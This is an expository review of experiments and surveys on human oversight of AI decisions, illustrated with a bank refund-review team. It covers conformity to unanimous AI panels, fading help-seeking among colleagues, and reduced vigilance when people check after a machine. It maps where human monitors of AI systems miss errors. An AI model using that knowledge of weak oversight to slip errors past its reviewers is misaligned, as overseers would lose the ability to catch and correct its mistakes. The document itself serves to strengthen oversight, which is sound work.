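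At these rates, second opinions improve accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a third of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, they would prevent 0.6 errors per 100 cases and cause 5.8 new ones. They could still be worthwhile if missing an AI error did at least ten times as much harm as wrongly overruling the AI. That might be true for a system that controls something dangerous, but would rarely be true for a card refund.

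These rates probably understate what a competent colleague could contribute. Judging by the published agreement rates, the workers who agreed with the AI most were right about 72% of the time, while those who agreed with it least were right only about 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Participants saw only a one-word verdict, with no reasons that might have helped them tell who was right.

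In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI. This did not significantly change how much they relied on the first AI, so participants do not seem to have been siding with a fellow human. But they never met the worker who gave the human opinion, and it is much easier to disagree with an anonymous stranger than with a colleague in person.

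In a third experiment, with 336 people, second opinions appeared only on request, and only about 37% of those who could ask for one ever did. Participants who asked and received opinions from workers who usually agreed with the AI accepted 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people who had no second opinions. They did not reject significantly more right answers. The result is promising, but it rests on 31 people who chose to ask and may have differed from the comparison group in ways the researchers could not measure. In an office, asking also means admitting uncertainty to a colleague.

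### When several AIs agree

Reviewers can also ask several AIs. In a Japanese-language experiment reported in *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people each made 50 predictions about somebody's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date wanted to meet their partner again. Participants first answered on their own, then read advice from one, three or five AIs and gave a final answer. The AIs were simple decision trees, each right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o wrote explanations for their predictions.

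The table shows what people did when they disagreed at first with the AI or with the majority of the three AIs.

| | One AI | Three AIs, divided | Three AIs, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a right answer: income | 49% | 60% | 21% |
| Kept a right answer: reoffending | 73% | 75% | 42% |
| Kept a right answer: dating | 56% | 65% | 32% |
| Switched to the right answer: income | 59% | 46% | 90% |
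| Switched to the right answer: reoffending | 36% | 31% | 54% |
| Switched to the right answer: dating | 42% | 37% | 59% |

People gave up right answers much more often when all three AIs disagreed with them. On average, they rated the pressure from the AIs below 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, so they may not have felt bullied. Some did describe social pressure, and one wrote of feeling obliged to go along with the majority. In a test with another 88 people, giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone made no significant difference to how much people followed them.

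Following a unanimous panel can be sensible. Participants were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice. If the AIs made their mistakes independently, a participant who disagreed with all three should have expected them to be right 88% of the time. If the panel split two to one against the participant, the majority would be right only 57% of the time, the same as a single AI that disagreed with them. Participants did treat a divided panel much like a single AI.

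If the three AIs always made the same mistakes, however, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than one AI's answer, and the 88% would fall to 57%. At the bank, this could happen if two reviewers asked the same chatbot about a case and each reported its answer as their own view. The third reviewer would see two colleagues agreeing and might drop a sound objection, even though only the chatbot had judged the case. She could avoid this by asking them what they had thought before they consulted the chatbot.

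A single dissenting AI can make people less likely to switch to the majority's answer. In the reoffending task, people switched 67% of the time when all five AIs agreed and 38% when four did. In the dating task, the figures were 65% and 42%. Dissent did not always help, since people in the reoffending task who had at first disagreed with the majority ended up right 67% of the time when the AIs were unanimous and 37% when one dissented. The researchers did not choose at random which cases would divide the AIs, so some of these differences may reflect how hard the cases were.

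### Using AI to protect dissent

Some teams appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) cites research showing that such objections can seem insincere and that the advocate risks losing acceptance in the group. Software could take the role without the second risk, because it has no standing in the group to lose. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving the role to a language model in groups that make decisions with AI advice.

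*Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces a system that can speak for a group member who is afraid to object. The member sends the objection privately to the AI, which rewords it and presents it to the group as its own. When nobody has sent an objection, the AI writes a counterargument itself, so the others cannot tell which objections came from a person.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* tested a system of this kind on 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", who chatted online about whom to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe choice and the junior towards a bold one, and the junior believed the seniors would decide on a bonus. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. The AI produced its own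 counterarguments, and in some groups it also passed on the junior's private messages.

Counterarguments from the AI itself made the atmosphere more flexible and left people more satisfied. When the AI could pass on private messages, juniors participated more, but they were less satisfied and felt less psychological safety (the belief that one can object without suffering for it). The private channel was supposed to increase both.

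One possible reason is that a junior who alone favoured the bold choice worried that the seniors would guess who was behind the AI's message. The junior also got no credit if the argument succeeded. *Voice for the Voiceless*, which appears to be an earlier draft of the same study, describes this trade-off between anonymity and recognition. If the researchers split the groups evenly, only 12 juniors used each version, so the results could change in a larger study. The tasks also had no right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether protecting dissent leads to better decisions.

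For the bank, the safer design seems to be an AI that routinely argues against approving a case, whether or not anyone has doubts. A reviewer with the same concerns can then agree with it in public. Its objections would have to be good, though, because Lu and colleagues' experiments show that people also abandon right answers in response to bad objections.

### Admitting doubt at work

People who object often have to admit first that they do not understand something. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026) describes a November 2026 survey of 10,417 workers in North and Latin America, Europe and Australia, in which 56% said that AI made it feel riskier to admit not knowing something at work. This figure was 71% among those aged 18 to 29 and 44% among those aged 45 and over. Of all respondents, 49% said that managers and colleagues expected them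 to have asked AI before asking a person, and 37% said they had pretended to know something in the previous six months.

Use.AI, which The Next Web's *Nearly half of adults would hide AI use in their work* describes as an AI aggregation platform, sponsored the survey. Such a company benefits if employers believe that staff should ask AI first. More importantly, the survey asked people how AI had changed their feelings, which they may not be able to judge. There is also no earlier figure to compare with the 37%, and people pretended to know things long before chatbots existed.

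Another survey, on a narrower subject, found less pretending. The software company WalkMe polled 2,037 American workers, and Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports that the share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting had fallen since the year before. People may have become more comfortable admitting ignorance of AI, or they may have learned more about it.

In *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team*, Seth and Edmondson (2026) argue that AI errors create "trust ambiguity", in which people lose confidence in both the AI and their own judgement. An opaque system also makes it harder for a team to work out together what went wrong. They recommend that leaders admit their own mistakes, encourage experiments and agree in advance how the team will handle failures. The argument is plausible, since a reviewer who doubts her own judgement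 has less reason to object. But Lu and colleagues' participants became more willing to overrule the AI when they had a reason to distrust it, so distrust can also encourage people to speak up.

To find out whether its employees object less once they have AI, a company could introduce it to some teams several months before others and count the objections in each team's case records. It would need to compare the objections with the number of errors in those cases. If AI halves the errors and objections also halve, people are as willing to speak up as before. The company should also check a random sample of cases for errors that nobody questioned.

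### When the colleague got the answer from AI

The experiments with the risk score, the film reviews and the AI panels mainly tested whether people would contradict an AI. The Korean experiment tested whether a junior would contradict seniors, whose preference came from their instructions, not an AI. None of these experiments isolated what happens when someone has to contradict a colleague who took a wrong answer from an AI. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, some group members cited the machine to support their view, but everyone in the group had seen the same prediction.

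When a colleague's answer came from a chatbot, objecting to it could be easier, because a reviewer can blame the chatbot, or harder, because she is implying that her colleague did not check it. He may defend the answer more stubbornly once he has put his name to it. She may also mistake his agreement with the chatbot for independent support and conclude that she is wrong.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by giving participants a case file and asking for a private answer. They would then see the same wrong answer, with the same reasons, from one of four sources: an AI, a colleague who had worked alone, a colleague who said he had taken it from an AI, or a colleague and an AI that had reached it separately. Each participant would then discuss the case with the colleague and submit a joint answer, while those in the AI-only version would discuss it with the AI. In some cases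 the answer shown should be correct, so that people who object to everything do not look like good checkers.

The researchers should measure what share of the participants who privately disagreed said so in the discussion. Counting all objections would not separate people who missed the error from people who saw it and kept quiet. Detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in the share who spoke up would take about 170 people who privately disagreed in each version of the study, or 340 participants per version if half spotted the error. If people objected less to the colleague who had copied the AI than to the one who had worked alone, the researchers could ask them how likely they thought the answer was to be right. Those who kept quiet but still thought it was wrong would have done so for social reasons, and a team could help them by routinely questioning every AI-assisted decision, whoever had approved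 it.

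## Workplace records and surveys on whether colleagues still turn to each other

Reviewers can only disagree about a case if they talk about it, and many of those conversations start with a small question. One of the bank's reviewers who wonders whether a shop's refund history looks odd can now ask a chatbot instead of a colleague. In surveys, many workers say they and their teammates ask each other less than they used to. But records of how people spend their working time suggest that AI users often have more contact with colleagues.

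### What workers say

In October 2026, *Harvard Business Review* published a survey of just over 1,000 American desk workers by Kate Niederhoffer, Jeffrey Hancock and colleagues. It came from BetterUp and Stanford University, which also produced the workslop survey. According to SmarterArticles' *AI at Work* (2026), 83% of respondents said that AI replaces a teammate when they need quick information, and 37% said the same of a routine conversation. Only 20% said they habitually went to AI rather than to colleagues, but 49% said that teammates asked AI first and so came to them less often.

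The last two figures are compatible. If each of a worker's three teammates has a 20% chance of being a habitual AI user, the chance that at least one of them is one is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. But the respondents had to guess why their teammates had stopped asking, and a colleague may also stop because he has learned the job.

The more respondents turned to AI instead of teammates, the less trust and coordination they reported. Werdmuller (2026), in *AI can weaken relationships between people*, writes that both drop by at least 20% when people start asking AI instead of a colleague. A survey like this can't show a drop, because it compares different people rather than following the same people as they take up AI.

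Poor teamwork may also drive people to AI. In a commentary, Downes (2026) suggests, partly in jest, that colleagues should try being better colleagues. He recalls that when a manager proposed that somebody help him with some coding, the answer was "Just use Claude."

A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose half of all workers are in helpful teams, where trust averages 8 out of 10, and half are in unhelpful teams, where it averages 4. AI changes nobody's trust, but 60% of people in unhelpful teams turn to it instead of their colleagues, compared with 20% in helpful teams. The people who turn to AI will then report an average trust of 5, compared with 6.7 for everyone else. Their trust is 25% lower, a larger gap than Werdmuller's figure, even though AI didn't reduce it.

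Other correlations point the opposite way. Vorvoreanu, Graham and colleagues (2025) report in *New employee Copilot usage* that, among 125 interns at Microsoft, those who used its AI assistant Copilot more frequently also felt better socialised. But Microsoft sells Copilot, and keen interns may both use it more and make more effort to settle in, so this is no better evidence of cause than the earlier correlations.

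Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and ran 53 interviews. According to MindLounge's *Who do we ask when we can ask AI?* (2026), employees had begun to try Claude before asking each other, and some junior staff went to senior colleagues for answers less often. Some employees were glad to take up less of their colleagues' time. About half of those interviewed had noticed no change in how their team worked together. Staff at an AI company probably started taking their questions to AI sooner than most workers, so the findings may be an early sign of what will happen elsewhere, or they may apply only to an unusual workplace.

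Clutch, a marketplace for business services, surveyed 669 American workers who regularly use AI. According to MindLounge, 57% said that AI had created silos on their teams, while 90% said they collaborated with coworkers as much as before or more. At least 47% must have given both answers, which seem contradictory. They may have judged their own habits more kindly than their team's, or both answers could be accurate if people were working more closely with a few colleagues and less with the rest.

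### What it costs to ask

When you ask a colleague for help, you admit that you cannot solve the problem alone, may look less competent, and will owe a favour. Researchers use the term "help-seeker's dilemma" for the choice between avoiding these drawbacks and getting an answer. Helping also takes the colleague's time and attention, and people who get too many requests can become exhausted. A chatbot removes most of the drawbacks for the person asking, because no colleague sees the question and nobody expects a favour in return. In the Clutch survey, 76% of respondents said that embarrassment had at some point led them to take a work question to AI instead of a colleague.

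These drawbacks of asking a colleague can lead people to choose the less accurate adviser. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to a reviewer. Her colleague is right 90% of the time and the chatbot 80%, but asking the colleague loses her 2 points in embarrassment and favours owed. The colleague's advice is then worth 9 − 2 = 7 points and the chatbot's is worth 8, so she asks the chatbot. Even a colleague who was always right would only match the chatbot's 8 points. If the chatbot were right only half the time, perhaps on an unwritten rule of the bank, its advice would be worth 5 points and she would still ask her colleague.

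Her calculation leaves out what other people gain from her question. A colleague who hears about an odd refund learns what kind of case is coming in and may mention a similar one.

Chow and colleagues tested whether using AI makes people less willing to ask a colleague for feedback. In their study, 248 American knowledge workers each read about ten scenarios in which they were preparing a presentation due the same day. They had done a task with AI in some scenarios and without it in others. For each scenario, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they would value, seek and use a particular colleague's feedback, giving 2,444 sets of ratings in all.

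On average, using AI lowered participants' willingness to seek help by 0.24 points and their sense of connection with the colleague by 0.25 points. Connection was measured by how comfortable they would be involving that person in the task.

| What the task required | Change in willingness to seek help when AI had been used |
|---|---|
| Ideas (brainstorming) | −0.41 |
| Feedback on the work itself | −0.26 |
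| Reassurance about one's own view | −0.17 (could be chance) |
| Information | −0.12 (could be chance) |

These effects are modest. Average willingness ranged from about 3.6 for information to 4.0 for reassurance, so people still leaned towards asking. Willingness to ask for information changed little, even though most workers in the BetterUp survey now get quick information from AI. This may be because participants were already least inclined to consult colleagues about facts, and because the researchers asked whether they would seek feedback after using AI, not where they would go first.

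Brainstorming may have suffered most because it is hard to tell when a list of ideas is good enough. One participant thought AI would give better results than coworkers. Whether the AI did the whole task or only assisted made no significant difference, and neither did access to the company's documents.

Whether colleagues could see the AI being used mattered much more. In half of the AI scenarios, the participant used the AI in a shared workspace where colleagues could read the conversation. Willingness to seek help was 0.31 points higher in those scenarios than when the participant used AI privately. The average AI scenario was 0.24 points below the scenarios without AI, which implies that shared use was about 0.09 points below them and private use about 0.39. The published analysis does not test those two differences directly, but they suggest that most of the reluctance to seek help came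 with private use.

Participants said that sharing a chatbot conversation saved them from explaining the problem from scratch and showed that they had already tried to solve it. It also spared them from having to reveal their AI use, which can reduce colleagues' trust in them. But it may shift the work to the helper, who has to read a long exchange to find the question.

The same people rated scenarios with and without AI, and the screen highlighted the details that varied, so some may have exaggerated the contrast. Chow and colleagues also excluded people who distrusted AI or seldom used it. They conclude that colleague relationships are more vulnerable among junior staff than among managers, because junior staff scored 0.50 points lower on help-seeking. That comparison included only 21 managers and used only the AI scenarios, so junior staff may be just as reluctant to ask for help when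 they have no AI.

### What company records show

Workplace records don't rely on people remembering how they used to behave. In *The Effects of Generative AI on Collaboration and Social Networks*, Rizzo (2026) used automatically collected data on more than 12,000 knowledge workers over 13 months, while their organisation introduced Copilot in stages. Collaboration time rose across communication channels, and AI users interacted with more colleagues. Their contacts were also less likely to work with one another, which suggests that AI users were reaching beyond their usual circle. But a larger share of their collaboration was with people they already had a strong working history with.

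It is hard to tell what would have happened without Copilot. A staged rollout helps because some people have the tool while others are still waiting for it. Suppose one department gets Copilot and its staff go from 10 hours of collaboration a week to 12, while staff in a department that is still waiting go from 10 to 11. Something other than Copilot must have caused the waiting department's extra hour, so the researchers subtract it and attribute the remaining hour to Copilot. When the second department gets Copilot, they can compare it with a third that is still waiting. This method is called staggered difference-in-differences.

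The method assumes that the departments would have changed by the same amount without Copilot. That would be false if the organisation gave the tool first to departments about to start a big joint project. The method also assumes that Copilot doesn't affect the waiting departments, which is doubtful here because meetings can include people from both groups. If Copilot users arrange more meetings with colleagues who are still waiting, meeting hours rise in both departments and the estimate is too low.

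Rizzo's second method estimates the effect of using Copilot, not just having it. People may use Copilot most in months when they have a lot to coordinate, and in a simple comparison the effects of a busy month would then look like effects of Copilot. To deal with this, the method compares each worker with the same worker at other times, which removes lasting differences such as sociability. It also uses an instrument, which is something that changes how much people use Copilot but affects their collaboration only through that use.

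*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which half of 6,000 workers, chosen by lottery, received an early version of Copilot. Over six months, workers given Copilot spent an average of 1.4 fewer hours a week on email than the rest. That average includes workers who had Copilot but never used it. The published figures imply that just under half of those given Copilot counted as users. If the non-users saved no time, the users saved an average of about 3 hours a week, or 25% of their email time.

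In a staged rollout, the date a worker receives a licence could replace the lottery as the instrument. But if the licence came with training sessions where people met colleagues from other departments, those meetings would increase contact even among people who never used Copilot. Using the date as an instrument would then overstate Copilot's effect on contact.

The lottery results give less support to the idea that AI brings people together. Access to Copilot hardly changed the time people spent in meetings. Dillon and colleagues conclude that in its first year the tool mainly affected what workers could change on their own. Licences were scarce, so workers could not count on their colleagues having one. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the 56 firms, found that meeting time rose in some firms and fell in others, and that Copilot users replied to as many email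 conversations as before. If people have the same conversations in less time, measuring contact in hours will show a decline even though the number of conversations has not changed.

A smaller experiment found a large increase in contact between colleagues. In *The Impact of Generative AI Adoption on Organizational Networks*, Büchsenschuss, Koch-Bayram and colleagues (2026) studied 316 employees in 42 teams at a European technology services firm, some of whom received an AI assistant that drew on the firm's own knowledge. According to Innovative Human Capital, a consultancy, employees with the assistant gained 7.8 new collaboration ties, compared with 1.1 for those without it, and 5.2 new knowledge-sharing ties, compared with 0.8. The assistant was assigned at random, so the difference can't be explained by sociable people choosing to use AI.

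The reason is less certain. The first version of the paper proposed that AI acts as a translator between people with different expertise. The revised version, *GenAI adoption increases the density of knowledge and collaboration networks*, proposes instead that AI frees time for collaboration. Both versions add that AI makes its users more valuable as sources of knowledge. If colleagues sought out these users because they had the assistant, some of that contact might disappear once everybody had one.

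Some records suggest that work is becoming more solitary. In *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026), people who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks increased their communication actions in Microsoft's office software by 7.1%, and actions such as writing documents by 21.2%. For someone who had split their activity equally between the two, communication would fall from 50% to 47% of the total, even though they communicated more than before. People chose how much to use AI, so part of both increases may reflect a busy period rather than an effect of AI.

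Open-source software developers shifted towards working alone after they gained access to an AI coding assistant, according to a 2024 working paper described by MindLounge. Its co-author Frank Nagle told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that the reduction in collaboration may have long-term consequences. He also noted that less experienced developers save the time they would have spent asking senior ones for help. But open-source contributors can often choose whether to involve anyone else, while three reviewers who share a queue have less choice.

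### How contact can rise while questions disappear

Records of total hours can easily miss the loss of small questions between colleagues, because those questions take so little time. If a reviewer stops asking her colleagues ten two-minute questions a week but attends one extra half-hour meeting, her recorded time with them rises by ten minutes. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports a similar pattern in a study by the analytics company Happily.ai. In companies actively introducing AI, departments worked together better, but employees found it harder to ask each other for help.

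Rizzo found that people interacted with more colleagues while relying more on the ones they knew. The following invented figures show how one worker could do both, though the two results can seem contradictory.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues in contact | 10 | 12 |
| Hours of collaboration a week | 10 | 12 |
| Hours with the three closest colleagues | 6 (60%) | 7.8 (65%) |
| Time with each of the others | 34 minutes | 28 minutes |

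This worker collaborates more and knows more people, but each colleague she knows less well sees less of her. In a survey, she could truthfully report both that she collaborates more and that her team has silos.

Extra hours together are not always a good sign. Two colleagues who spend an afternoon repairing workslop add several hours to the collaboration record, but may trust each other less afterwards. Rizzo suggests a more neutral reason for the increase, which is that people need to interpret and verify AI output and get others to accept it.

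*Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this idea. The study followed three software teams at a consulting firm for around 13 months, comparing periods before and after they received AI tools. Performance rose, while the number of code changes stayed flat. The researchers infer that developers spent less effort on routine code and more on complex reasoning and validation. With three teams and no comparison group, other changes at the firm could have contributed. If more of a team's work consists of checking, its members may need to talk more, though they may not enjoy it. The likely strain is that reviewers can't keep up, as suggested by the title of *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of a software company that gave its developers AI coding tools without usage limits.

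Tang and colleagues (2023), as summarised by Chow and colleagues, found that employees who worked more with AI were lonelier and slept worse, but also helped their colleagues more because they felt a stronger need for company. A record of who helped whom would have captured the extra help but not the loneliness. The result is consistent with Chow and colleagues' own finding, because a person can offer more help while asking for less. But people who offer help have to guess what a colleague needs, and they can't answer a question they don't know the colleague has.

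Workplace records are the better evidence on how much contact colleagues have, and they give little reason to think that AI generally reduces contact within companies. The evidence that people take small questions to AI instead of colleagues comes from weaker study designs, but the surveys and scenarios agree on it, and none of the records contradict them. Whether this lowers trust is still unknown, because the only direct evidence is a correlation, which could arise if people with unhelpful teammates both trust them less and use AI more.

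A company could test whether colleagues still turn to each other by introducing AI in stages. Before and after each stage, it would ask every employee about trust, both in teams with AI and in teams that don't have it yet. It should also count questions to colleagues separately from other messages. In June 2026, researchers at Georgetown University registered a trial, *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, but they have not yet reported results.

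### What a checking team would lose

In most office work, asking AI instead of a colleague saves someone an interruption. In an oversight team, though, the question may also be the only sign that the AI under review has started making a new kind of mistake. Suppose the three reviewers at the bank each see one odd refund caused by the same faulty rule. A single odd case looks like an accident, so the team notices the pattern only if at least two reviewers mention theirs. If each has a 60% chance of doing so, the team finds the pattern 65% of the time. If that chance falls to 40% because reviewers ask a chatbot instead, the team finds it 35% of the time. A one-third drop in the number of cases mentioned therefore cuts the team's chance of finding the fault by nearly half.

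The chatbot can't replace colleagues comparing cases if each reviewer consults it in a separate conversation, because each conversation covers only one odd case. If it runs on the same model as the AI under review, it may also fail to detect that AI's faulty reasoning.

People also seem to seek fewer second opinions from colleagues. MyIQ, a company that sells cognitive tests, surveyed more than 22,000 employees in 2026. Among regular AI users, 59% said they asked colleagues for a second opinion less often, and 46% said they knew less about how their colleagues approach problems, according to MindLounge. Reviewers need that knowledge to decide whose judgement to rely on for which cases. Like the other surveys, this one is limited by its reliance on people's own beliefs about how they have changed.

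In Chow and colleagues' scenarios, people who had used AI were clearly less willing to ask for feedback on their work. They were also less willing to seek reassurance, but that drop could have been due to chance. The two drops did not differ significantly from each other, so the difference between them may not be real. If AI use does discourage people from seeking feedback more than reassurance, that is a problem for an oversight team, which needs colleagues to look for faults in each other's decisions more than it needs them to agree.

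Closer contact with familiar colleagues could help, since a reviewer may find it easier to tell a trusted colleague that he has missed something. But two people who have worked together for years may have picked up the same blind spots, which neither will notice if they always check each other's cases. New reviewers, who have no strong ties yet, may also get fewer chances to learn from the others. In the Clutch survey, 76% worried that newer employees were missing out on learning from colleagues, and a third had noticed less mentoring. A manager who assigned second checkers at random would at least make sure that every pair of reviewers sometimes saw each other's decisions.

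The team can also make it easier to ask for help. Chow and colleagues cite research from 2007 in which a workplace's norms about helping had more effect than personality on whether people asked for help. Werdmuller recommends asking in channels that the whole team can read, with leaders doing so first. This would also help the three reviewers connect related cases, because when one of them posts an odd refund, a colleague who saw something similar last week and thought it was an accident can see the post.

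## Experiments on people who check work after a machine

If each of two reviewers misses 20% of errors, together they should miss only 4%, because the second misses 20% of the errors that the first missed. A third reviewer would cut that to 0.8%. The same calculation applies when one of the reviewers is a machine.

People may check less carefully in a team than they would alone. If two reviewers each independently miss 30% of errors, 9% escape both. That is still better than one careful reviewer who misses 20%, and the second reviewer would add nothing only if each missed about 45%. The volunteer's dilemma predicts that people will put in less effort, but only experiments can show how much less.

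The calculation also assumes that the errors the first reviewer misses are no harder to find than the rest. Suppose half of all errors are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 35%. Each reviewer still misses 20% on average, but together they miss 6.25% instead of 4%. If the 20% are all errors that neither reviewer would recognise, the second check catches nothing more, however hard they both try.

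### One person checking after another

*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes two earlier experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022) on sequential double checks. Participants ran a simulated chemical plant and had to check the quality of the chemicals while doing other tasks. When the second checker could not see the first one's ratings, neither reduced their effort. When the second checker could see them, and the first was almost always right, the second checked much less and missed more defects than people working alone. Even so, pairs found more defects than individuals in both experiments.

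The first checker's reliability seems to affect how carefully the second person checks. In a document-checking study by Conte and Jacobs (1997), which Cymek also describes, the second person spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable colleague, but not after a less reliable one.

Participants in Cymek's 2024 experiments had no competing tasks. A total of 117 people looked for the letter E in 320 grey, blurred images that resembled breast X-rays. The images contained only 36 Es, along with many Fs as distractions. Participants could see part of an image clearly only by moving a small window over it with the mouse, so the software recorded how much of it they examined and for how long. In each experiment, about 20 people worked alone, about 20 believed they were the first of two inspectors, and about 20 believed they were the second.

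In the first experiment, second inspectors saw nothing of their partner's work. In the second, they saw marks that supposedly came from the partner but were placed by a script. To imitate a reliable colleague who gets tired, the script marked every E in the first three quarters of the images and none in the last quarter. The table gives detection for the last quarter when marks were visible, and for the whole experiment when they were hidden.

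| | Es found, marks hidden | Es found, marks visible | Seconds per image, marks visible | False alarms in 320 images, marks visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40% | 36% | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| First inspector | 50% | 44% | 8.9 | 3.8 |
| Second inspector | 46% | 34% | 7.0 | 0.4 |
| The two together | 71% | 67% | 16.0 | 4.3 |

When the marks were hidden, people in pairs worked as hard as people on their own. Together they found 71%, close to the 73% that the simple calculation predicts for two independent inspectors with their individual scores.

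When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent 21% less time on each image than first inspectors. But they did not spend significantly less time, or find significantly fewer Es, than people working alone. Much of the 21% gap arose because first inspectors, who knew a colleague would see their marks, took longer than people working alone. The difference between first inspectors and people working alone just missed statistical significance.

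Hiding the first result made little difference to how many Es the pairs found. In the last quarter, they found 70% when the marks were hidden and 67% when they were visible. However, Cymek calculated the pairs' scores by combining the finds of two people who had never seen each other's marks. In a real team, the second inspector would have seen the marks on the 44% of Es that the first had found, and might have looked less carefully at the rest of the image. The groups were also too small to reveal anything but large effects.

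Together, the four experiments suggest that hiding the first result matters most when checkers are busy with other work. In one breast screening study, hiding the first reading slightly increased both detections and false alarms.

### Two people watching one machine

Psychologists working with NASA doubted the value of a second checker more than 25 years ago. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events, such as a gauge entering its red zone, but failed to announce 6 of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of those six events, while students without it missed 0.2. Yet the students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 compared with 84.

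A second experiment compared 48 two-person crews with 48 individuals, all using the aid. On average, participants missed 1.9 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.3 of its six wrong instructions. A second person made no significant difference to either number, and Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported the same result when they published the study in 2000. The participants were students using simple software, and the co-pilots also had arithmetic problems to solve, so the results are weak evidence about today's cockpits or AI systems.

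Skitka's error counts cannot show whether people in crews checked less often. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey measured this directly in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016). Their 36 participants ran a simulated chemical plant in which an automated system made 144 decisions. To check a decision, a participant had to open two readings. Some participants were solely responsible for checking, while others believed that they shared the task with a partner and that only the team's result would count.

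People working alone checked 112 decisions on average, and people with a partner checked 85. Two people checking independently, each as often as those working alone, would have covered about 137 decisions between them. The pairs covered 125, not significantly more than one person working alone. Over the 48 minutes, people with a partner gradually checked slightly less, while people working alone checked slightly more.

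The automation in that experiment never failed, but Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two experiments in which automation did fail. People who worked in pairs and expected to be evaluated only as a team found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and together the pairs did no better than one person.

If the checkers' misses are independent, a 25% loss cancels the benefit of a second checker only when one person alone would find at least 89% of the failures. Someone who would find 40% alone, like the participants in the letter search, would drop to 30%, but two such people would together still find 51%. A second checker is therefore most useful where individuals do badly.

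### A person working after a robot

In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) had 42 students search 320 images of circuit boards for cracked capacitors, scratches and soldering faults. One group worked alone, while the other received images that a robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects (94.8%), and all five it missed were in the last quarter of the images.

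Students working alone found 4.2 of those five defects on average, and students working after the robot found 3.3. But both groups uncovered about 90% of each board and spent the same time on it, around 19 seconds at first and 11 by the end. Both also said they had tried hard and felt responsible for the task.

Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students who worked after the robot looked at the circuit boards without fully taking in what they saw. They cite an earlier study of an automated assistant in which people opened the information that would have revealed an error, failed to notice the error, and afterwards did not know what the information had been. If the same thing happened with the circuit boards, an employer could not detect the problem from activity logs. A bank's software might record that a reviewer opened every page of a file and took as long as usual, even though she was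 no longer paying much attention.

The following figures show how many defects would escape out of 1,000.

| Who inspects | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| A person alone | 160 (16%) |
| The robot alone | 52 (5.2%) |
| The robot, then a person with the attention measured | 18 (1.8%) |
| The robot, then a person as attentive as one working alone | 8 (0.8%) |

The robot and the person together miss far fewer defects than either would alone, but more than twice as many as they would if the person's attention had not declined.

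This calculation is based on five defects and a small experiment. The students signed up for one of two separately advertised studies, one about working with robots and one about visual inspection, so the groups may have differed from the start. The published p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give roughly 0.06. In an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020), people who filled gift bags with a robot did no worse than when they worked alone, though they tended to report less effort.

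Besides social loafing, the rarity of unmarked defects could explain the result. People generally overlook things that they rarely find, even when nobody shares the task. By the last quarter, the students who worked after the robot had searched 240 images without finding an unmarked defect. Defects were not rare for the students working alone, who came across 24 in every quarter.

A researcher could separate these explanations by giving people working alone boards on which defects were equally rare. If they found 4.2 of the five defects, the cause would be the robot. If they found only 3.3, the cause would be rarity, and making people feel more responsible might not help much.

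### Checking what language models write

No one appears to have directly replicated the circuit-board experiment with a language model in place of the robot. Several recent studies measure how well people catch a language model's errors, but they lack a comparison group that did the same work alone.

In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught between a quarter and a third of the errors that researchers had planted. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They noticed 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

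As with the lie-detection algorithm, most objections would be mistaken if errors were rare. If 5% of the AI's ratings were wrong, experts who reviewed 1,000 of them would object to 22 wrong ratings and 95 correct ones, and a second reviewer who looked only at the objections might start to dismiss them. The experts seldom revised their own ratings after seeing the AI's, even though they often recognised its errors. An oversight team therefore needs to record whether somebody noticed an error and whether anybody corrected it.

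People may check a language model's work less when they are in a team. *Less Deliberate in Teams* (2026) surveyed students who used language models for programming. The share who ran tests on the model's code was 59.5% in individual assignments and 20.5% in team projects. The share who did no checking rose only from 3.7% to 8.1%, so most students still checked the code in some way in team projects, but fewer used the most demanding method. This is only an association, since team projects may be harder to test or one member may run the tests for everyone.

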